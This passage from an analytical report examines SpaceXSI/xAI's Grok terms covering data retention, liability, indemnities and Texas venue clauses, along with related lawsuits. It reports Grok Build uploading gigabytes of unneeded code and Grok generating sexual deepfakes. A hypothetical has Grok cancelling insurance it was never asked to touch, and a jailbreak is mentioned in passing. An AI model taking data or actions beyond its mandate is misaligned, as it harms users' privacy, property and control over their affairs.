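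### Thirty days, or an hour at most

By default, SpaceXSI deletes business content within 30 days after the interaction or session ends. It may keep the minimum necessary for longer if the law requires it or the data is needed for safety, security or an investigation. The period starts when the session ends, so content from a session that stays open for weeks can remain for well over 30 days. In May, a different period could be set only by agreement in an order form. Now SpaceXSI can also set one in the documentation or "conspicuous notices within the Services", both of which it writes.

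Zero Data Retention (ZDR) replaces this rule for API customers who choose it:

1. The customer sends a prompt through the ZDR-enabled API.
2. SpaceXSI holds the prompt and answer only as far as it needs them to generate and return the response.
3. It deletes both when it delivers the response, or one hour after the model finishes, whichever comes first.
4. It keeps no logs or backups of the content, even for safety, debugging or legal compliance.

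SpaceXSI also creates no de-identified data from ZDR use. The drawback is that nobody can recover the content from the company later, even with a subpoena, so a bank that must keep records of advice to its clients has to store them itself. SpaceXSI has to detect misuse while it processes the request.

### Personal and health data

A US clinic that wants to send patient records to Grok needs both ZDR and a business associate agreement, a contract that US health privacy law requires for many suppliers that handle patient data. In June 2025 xAI also barred sensitive personal data, payment-card data and "large or routine volumes" of any personal data without a separate agreement. The current terms have no such list, but SpaceXSI requires customers to send all personal data through ZDR.

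This is hard to reconcile with the preceding clause, under which the *Data Processing Addendum* (SpaceXSI, 2026) covers any personal data that a customer submits. In the addendum, SpaceXSI promises to report security breaches within 48 hours where feasible, give 15 days' notice of new subcontractors that will handle the data, and delete the data when the contract ends. But it also notes repeatedly that under ZDR it will have no data to protect, disclose or delete. Most of these promises therefore matter mainly for data outside ZDR, which the customer was not supposed to send and for which SpaceXSI disclaims responsibility.

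One way to reconcile the clauses is to read the addendum as covering accidental submissions. The enterprise terms forbid only intentional submission of personal data outside ZDR and require "reasonable efforts" to stop users from submitting it. If a learner typed her surname into the tutoring app, the company would then be in breach only if it had not made those efforts. However, the addendum has no such allowance, and it prevails in a conflict.

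The two documents also differ on the consequences. In May, sending personal data outside ZDR was a material breach for every customer. The October terms make it a material breach only "if Customer elects ZDR", which seems to spare customers who never chose the option. The addendum, dated 22 September, still applies the rule to everyone. SpaceXSI may not have updated it, but until it does, the stricter rule probably applies. The safest course for the tutoring company is to use ZDR for any feature where learners can type freely. A firm whose staff use Grok in a browser is in a harder position, because the terms describe ZDR only as an API option. A manager there who pastes in a job applicant's CV has probably broken the rule.

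### The Grok Build uploads

The July 2026 discovery about the coding assistant Grok Build showed how hard such promises are to check. In one test, according to Axios, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company replied that it never retained the code of zero data retention (ZDR) customers, and Musk promised to delete the uploads. It remained unclear how long the company had stored the code, whether anyone had looked at it and how customers could confirm the deletion.

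The licence in the May enterprise terms covered only providing the service and doing enforcement and safety work. It is hard to see how gigabytes of unneeded code served either purpose. Consumers had a weaker case, because their licence covered any purpose and their terms counted "folders" and "drives" as Input. They could still have argued that they had not knowingly provided the extra files.

Musk's promise would be difficult to enforce as part of the consumer contract because SpaceXSI's terms, like xAI's in June 2025, exclude statements by company representatives from the agreement. Business customers can now request certifications and audit reports under the addendum, but SpaceXSI may send a summary instead. Deletion does not make an exposed password safe, so developers whose code contained passwords or access keys may have had to replace them.

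### One memo, four users

Suppose someone pastes a manufacturer's confidential memo into Grok and asks for a summary. The memo is about closing a factory and names the manager who will lose her job.

| Who pastes it | What SpaceXSI may do with it | Training | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor who is not logged in | Anything, including publish it | Yes, where permitted | No date given |
| Subscriber with training off | Anything the training setting does not rule out, including publish it | No | Up to 30 days after a request, with a legal exception |
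| Ordinary API customer | Run, secure and police the service | No, subject to disclosures and settings | Within 30 days of the session's end, with exceptions |
| ZDR customer | The same, but only while processing the request | No, and no copy remains | On delivery, or within an hour at most |

The manufacturer owns the memo in all four cases. If the visitor or the subscriber is an employee acting without permission, he has promised SpaceXSI rights he did not have. The manufacturer could argue that the licence does not bind it, but SpaceXSI would already have the memo and would owe the manufacturer no contractual duty of confidence. The disclosure could also weaken a later claim that the plan was a trade secret, since the law generally protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable care to keep it.

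That duty of confidence protects the ordinary API customer, but the manager's name is personal data, so pasting the memo without ZDR probably breaks the rules. Deleting the name may not be enough if the memo still identifies her. A customer with ZDR complies with the rules. If the manager later sues over her dismissal and asks what Grok was told about her, the only record will be the one the manufacturer kept.

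## Who pays when something goes wrong, and where disputes are heard

If Grok gives bad advice or gets a task wrong, consumers bear nearly all of the loss under their contract. The business contract is more balanced, unless the customer breaches the Acceptable Use Policy. Both contracts send disputes to courts in northern Texas. However, two federal judges in California have ruled that xAI's sign-up page did not give users enough notice of the terms to bind them.

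### What consumers can recover

SpaceXSI provides Grok "as is", which means it does not guarantee accurate answers or a working service. Users also agree not to rely on answers as professional advice. Suppose a woman files her tax return late because Grok gave her the wrong deadline, and she owes a $900 penalty. She has no claim for breach of warranty. She might still sue for negligence or under a consumer-protection law, but the contract limits what she could recover.

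SpaceXSI excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits or data, and its October text adds emotional and reputational harm to the examples. It caps its liability for other losses at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. If the woman uses Grok for free, she can recover at most $100 of her $900.

In April 2026 xAI's liability cap still had no exceptions, but the October cap does not apply to willful misconduct or gross negligence, which in Texas roughly means knowingly ignoring an extreme risk. The exclusion of indirect losses has no such exception. If SpaceXSI knowingly left users' chats on an open server and a thief used them to empty someone's bank account, the victim could claim more than $100 for the stolen money but nothing for the distress.

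The October text also brings back a list of harms for which the company accepts no liability at all, including personal injury and errors in content. xAI had such a list in early 2025 and dropped it that June. The list has no exception for gross negligence, so SpaceXSI could argue that it overrides the exception to the cap. A court might well refuse to enforce the list that far, and SpaceXSI acknowledges that some states and countries do not allow such limits.

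European users have more protection than others. SpaceXSI accepts responsibility to them for losses that were reasonably foreseeable or that its own breach caused. In January 2025, xAI also explicitly told them that the general limits on liability did not apply to them. SpaceXSI no longer says this, though it still seems to intend it.

### When Grok acts for the user

Users are responsible for Agentic Actions, including their "consequences, costs, or liabilities", and SpaceXSI makes no promise that these actions will be accurate, safe or legal.

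Suppose a man asks Grok to pay a $90 electricity bill. It pays $900 and also cancels his home insurance, which he never mentioned. Under the contract, he bears the loss from the overpayment because he asked Grok to pay the bill. It is less clear who is liable for the cancellation. SpaceXSI makes users responsible for Agentic Actions in general in one sentence, but in another they accept liability only for those "you direct". He could argue that he did not direct the cancellation.

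There is a reasonable case for making users responsible for the tasks they choose, since SpaceXSI cannot know whether a payment is a good idea. Making them responsible for the model's mistakes in carrying out those tasks is harder to justify, because only SpaceXSI can inspect or repair the model.

### The consumer's indemnity

If Grok sends a defamatory email in a consumer's name, the person it defames could sue both the consumer and SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI could then ask the consumer to pay its losses and legal fees, because consumers indemnify the company and its affiliates against claims "arising from or related to" their use of the service. SpaceXSI does not indemnify consumers.

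The user's indemnity of xAI has no upper limit and applies even if the user did nothing wrong. In January 2025 it had seven separate triggers, such as breaking the law or violating someone's privacy. xAI merged them into one broad clause in June 2025. Read literally, the clause covers xAI's costs even when the user sues xAI, though courts often read indemnities as covering only claims by third parties. European consumers are exempt from the indemnity.

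### What businesses and SpaceXSI owe each other

SpaceXSI promises business customers that the service will work materially as its documentation describes. If it does not, and the customer reports the fault within 30 days of discovering it, SpaceXSI must try to fix it or let the customer leave with a refund for the unused period. The promise does not cover faults that result from Output, so the customer bears the risk of wrong answers.

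Neither side can owe the other more than the customer's fees for the 12 months before the event that led to the first claim. This cap applies to all claims combined. A customer who pays $10,000 a month and suffers a loss after two months may therefore have a cap of only $20,000.

The cap does not apply to indemnities, confidentiality, intellectual property, gross negligence, fraud or willful misconduct. The confidentiality exception is valuable to customers because their prompts and answers count as confidential information. If SpaceXSI leaked them, its liability for direct losses would have no limit.

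The cap has two further exceptions that apply only to the customer's liability, one for unpaid fees and one for breaches of the AUP. If a learner jailbroke the tutoring company's app, SpaceXSI could argue that the company had lost the protection of the cap, even if its staff had done nothing wrong, because the company is responsible for its End Users. SpaceXSI still could not normally recover lost profits or goodwill from the company, because a breach of the AUP does not lift the separate exclusion of indirect losses.

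Both sides also give indemnities. SpaceXSI will defend a customer against claims that authorized use of the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but it excludes claims arising from products the customer built on the API, from combinations with software SpaceXSI has not approved, and from free or beta services. Much of what API customers do falls under the first exclusion, so SpaceXSI's indemnity is more useful to a firm whose staff use Grok in a browser.

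The customer's indemnity is broader. It covers third-party claims about the customer's products, prompts, use of Output and any breach of the AUP, and claims that arise because Zero Data Retention deleted something. End Users count as third parties here, so if a learner sued SpaceXSI over the tutoring app, the tutoring company would have to pay for the defence.

The two indemnities can overlap. Suppose an advertising agency asks Grok for a logo and innocently publishes one that resembles a registered trademark. SpaceXSI's indemnity excludes Output that the customer "intentionally or recklessly prompted" to infringe, which implies that it covers innocent cases. But the agency must indemnify SpaceXSI if the agency's use or distribution of Output infringes someone's rights, so each could claim indemnity from the other. An agency that publishes many generated images would benefit from an order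 form that states which indemnity prevails.

### Three users, in numbers

| User | Most SpaceXSI owes | Most the user owes without an AUP breach | Most the user owes after an AUP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | $100 | No cap | No cap |
| Subscriber who has paid four months at $30 | $120 | No cap | No cap |
| API customer who has paid $10,000 a month for a year | $120,000 | $120,000, plus unpaid fees and any indemnity | No cap |

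The figures assume that none of the other exceptions applies. If SpaceXSI's ordinary negligence caused each of the three a direct loss of $500,000, they would recover $100, $120 and $120,000. If the API customer caused SpaceXSI the same loss, the customer would owe $120,000, or the full $500,000 if it had breached the AUP. Consumers' liability has no limit with or without a breach, but a breach makes a claim against them easier to prove.

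SpaceXSI justifies the limits in its enterprise terms by saying they "are reflected in the pricing". This is fair for a large customer that can negotiate its order form. A company that charges $30 a month also cannot insure every decision its subscribers make. But consumers cannot pay more for a higher cap, and a limit of $120 gives the company little financial reason to prevent harm to any one of them.

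### From California arbitration to Texas courts

| Consumer version | Where disputes go | Time limit for claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | Arbitration under California law, with a 30-day opt-out | None stated |
| 9 June 2025 | Courts in Tarrant County, under Texas law | Two years |
| November 2025, from Zhu | Same courts, now also for disputes with affiliates | One year for federal claims |
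| 10 April 2026 | Courts in Tarrant or Wichita County | One year for federal claims, two years for state claims |
| 27 October 2026 | Same courts, with arbitration as a fallback; Irish courts for Europeans | One year for federal claims, two years and a day for state claims |

Arbitration under the January 2025 terms was fairly convenient for consumers. It took place by video or in the user's home county, and users could go to small claims court instead.

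The fallback in the October terms is arbitration, which applies only if a court will not enforce the choice of Texas courts and is much less convenient. It takes place in Tarrant County before a retired federal judge, it is confidential, and users cannot opt out. The arbitrator may not grant an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, so a user who wanted SpaceXSI to take down an image could win money but could not get the image removed.

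The clauses on courts also cover disputes with SpaceXSI's affiliates, such as SpaceX. Read literally, they mean that a Grok user who has a dispute with SpaceX about satellite internet must sue in Texas. A court would more likely limit them to disputes connected with Grok, because the main clause covers only disputes about the terms, the service or patents.

According to Zhu, the November 2025 version let xAI sue users in their own countries but required users to sue in Texas. SpaceXSI has since removed the company's right to do this from the main terms, but it can still sue Europeans in their own countries. Europeans could also sue at home until at least April 2026, but their disputes now go to Irish courts under Irish law. SpaceXSI applies the new rule only "to the extent permitted by law", and European law generally lets consumers sue in their own country whatever the contract says. A subscriber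 in Lyon can therefore probably still go to a French court.

### Class actions and time limits

Consumers and businesses both give up jury trials and class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. Consumers have done so since at least January 2025. The waiver matters most for small claims. Few lawyers would take a case worth $120, so the waiver could mean that nobody brings the claim of the subscriber in the table. SpaceXSI gives up the same rights but is far less likely to want a class action against its users.

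The time limits run from the event, even if the user discovers the harm later. If SpaceXSI leaked a chat in December 2026 and the user found out in January 2028, it would be too late for a federal claim, but a state claim would be possible until December 2028. Texas law does not let a contract set a limit shorter than two years for suing under it, which probably explains why SpaceXSI chose two years and a day. Businesses have that long for all claims.

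### Why Wichita County

Business customers must now sue in Wichita County. ConductAtlas quotes an earlier enterprise text, stored in July 2026, that also allowed Tarrant County. SpaceXSI's main office is in Austin, which is outside both counties and in a different federal court district.

Critics suspect that the company is choosing its judge. X adopted a similar clause before xAI did. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's X changes its terms of service to steer user lawsuits* reports law professor Steve Vladeck's observation that Wichita Falls was the only place in the district where a case was certain to go to Judge Reed O'Connor. O'Connor had refused to treat Tesla as an interested party in X's suit against the watchdog group Media Matters, and accused the group of seeking a "backdoor recusal". Vladeck also noted that X's terms allowed other courts, so not every case would go to O'Connor. SpaceXSI's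 consumer terms still allow other courts, but its enterprise terms no longer do.

The company's best argument for using a single set of courts is predictability, because it has users in every state and could otherwise have to fight the same dispute in dozens of places under different laws. American courts often accept this reasoning. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a California judge sent an antitrust case by the AI company Eliza Labs to Texas under X's terms, because Eliza had not shown "grave inconvenience". Predictability is a good reason to choose one place, but it does not explain why SpaceXSI chose Wichita Falls over Austin.

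### Skaggs and Rose: did users agree at all?

A forum-selection clause binds only people who accepted the contract. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a proposed class action about privacy, xAI asked to move the case from California to Texas. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. She held that neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave users clear enough notice of the terms. On the chat screen, the notice was at the bottom, far from the box where users type, and only the link's color, white instead of light gray, distinguished it from the surrounding text.

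Law professor Eric Goldman seemed unconvinced that empty space can "bury" a notice. In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, he noted that the company had cited many rulings in favor of such notices, and he expected an appeal.

*Rose v. X.AI* concerned the same sign-up page. Devin Rose opened a free account on 11 March 2025 and paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version, on 12 July. He says he did not realize the subscription would renew, could not work out how to cancel it, and was charged for three more months, bringing the total to $120, the same as for the subscriber in the table. He sued on behalf of a class of subscribers, and Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) puts the claim at $100 million.

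xAI asked the court to send Rose to arbitration under the terms in force when he signed up. Judge Noël Wise refused on 22 October 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) explains, a website's terms bind a user only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user does something that clearly shows agreement. Wise accepted that someone who opens an account expects some terms to apply. But Rose had clicked "Sign up with email", the second of four buttons, and the notice was at the very bottom of the screen. In a passage of the order quoted by Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, she wrote that after this click "Rose had no reason to continue reading".

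xAI replied that the page was uncluttered, so a reasonable user would see everything on it. Wise agreed that this can help, but in the cases xAI cited, users also had to acknowledge the terms explicitly. Goldman thinks those precedents are less decisive than she suggested. He also sees another possible flaw in the page: the notice referred to "continuing", while the buttons said "sign up".

Rose also had an argument that new terms had replaced the arbitration clause by the time he paid. xAI dropped arbitration in June 2025, a month before he subscribed, and the new terms would apply to him if continued use counts as acceptance, as xAI's own terms provided.

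The judge did not decide whether xAI's renewal practices were lawful, and her ruling does not bind other courts. Still, her reasoning could apply to the whole contract, because a user who never accepted the terms is not bound by the cap, the indemnity or the class-action waiver. The October fallback would not help SpaceXSI against such a user, because the arbitration clause is in the same contract. The same problem could affect the suit against Harwood, in which xAI has to show that he agreed to the rules he allegedly broke.

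Requiring new users to tick a box would probably solve the problem for future accounts. That is harder for existing users, but a pop-up like X's is one possible way. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York judge sent a user's case to Texas on 15 October 2026, partly because the user had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up about new terms. Goldman doubts that this click showed agreement, and points out that Chen had no lawyer to argue the point.

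### The St. Clair litigation

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok had generated explicit images of her and spread them on X, and asked for an emergency order against the company. The case, listed in Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026), went to Judge Andrew Carter.

xAI responded by suing her in Texas, before Judge O'Connor. It argued that she had broken the terms of service by suing in New York. In August it told the Texas court that she had signed those terms and that the dispute belonged in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Goldman reports that the company relied on X's terms, which it said applied because she had an X account.

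St. Clair asked O'Connor to dismiss the case. She called it "jurisdictional bullying" and accused xAI of using the clause to preempt her own suit, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. O'Connor's court ruled on 20 October 2026, but the outcome and the current status of the New York case are unconfirmed.

By April 2026, xAI's terms required users to go to court in Texas for any dispute arising from content or use of the service, "whether your or others'". That wording explicitly includes harm that other users do to them. If courts enforce it, a victim who once opened a Grok account must sue in Texas, even if the account has nothing to do with the images, while a victim who never opened one can sue at home.

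Few people who join a social network expect to give up their local courts if its chatbot generates images of them undressed, though the company can fairly argue that contracts should be enforced as written and that St. Clair could have chosen not to open an account. In September, a California judge declined to pause a proposed class action by women who say Grok made sexual deepfakes of them, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
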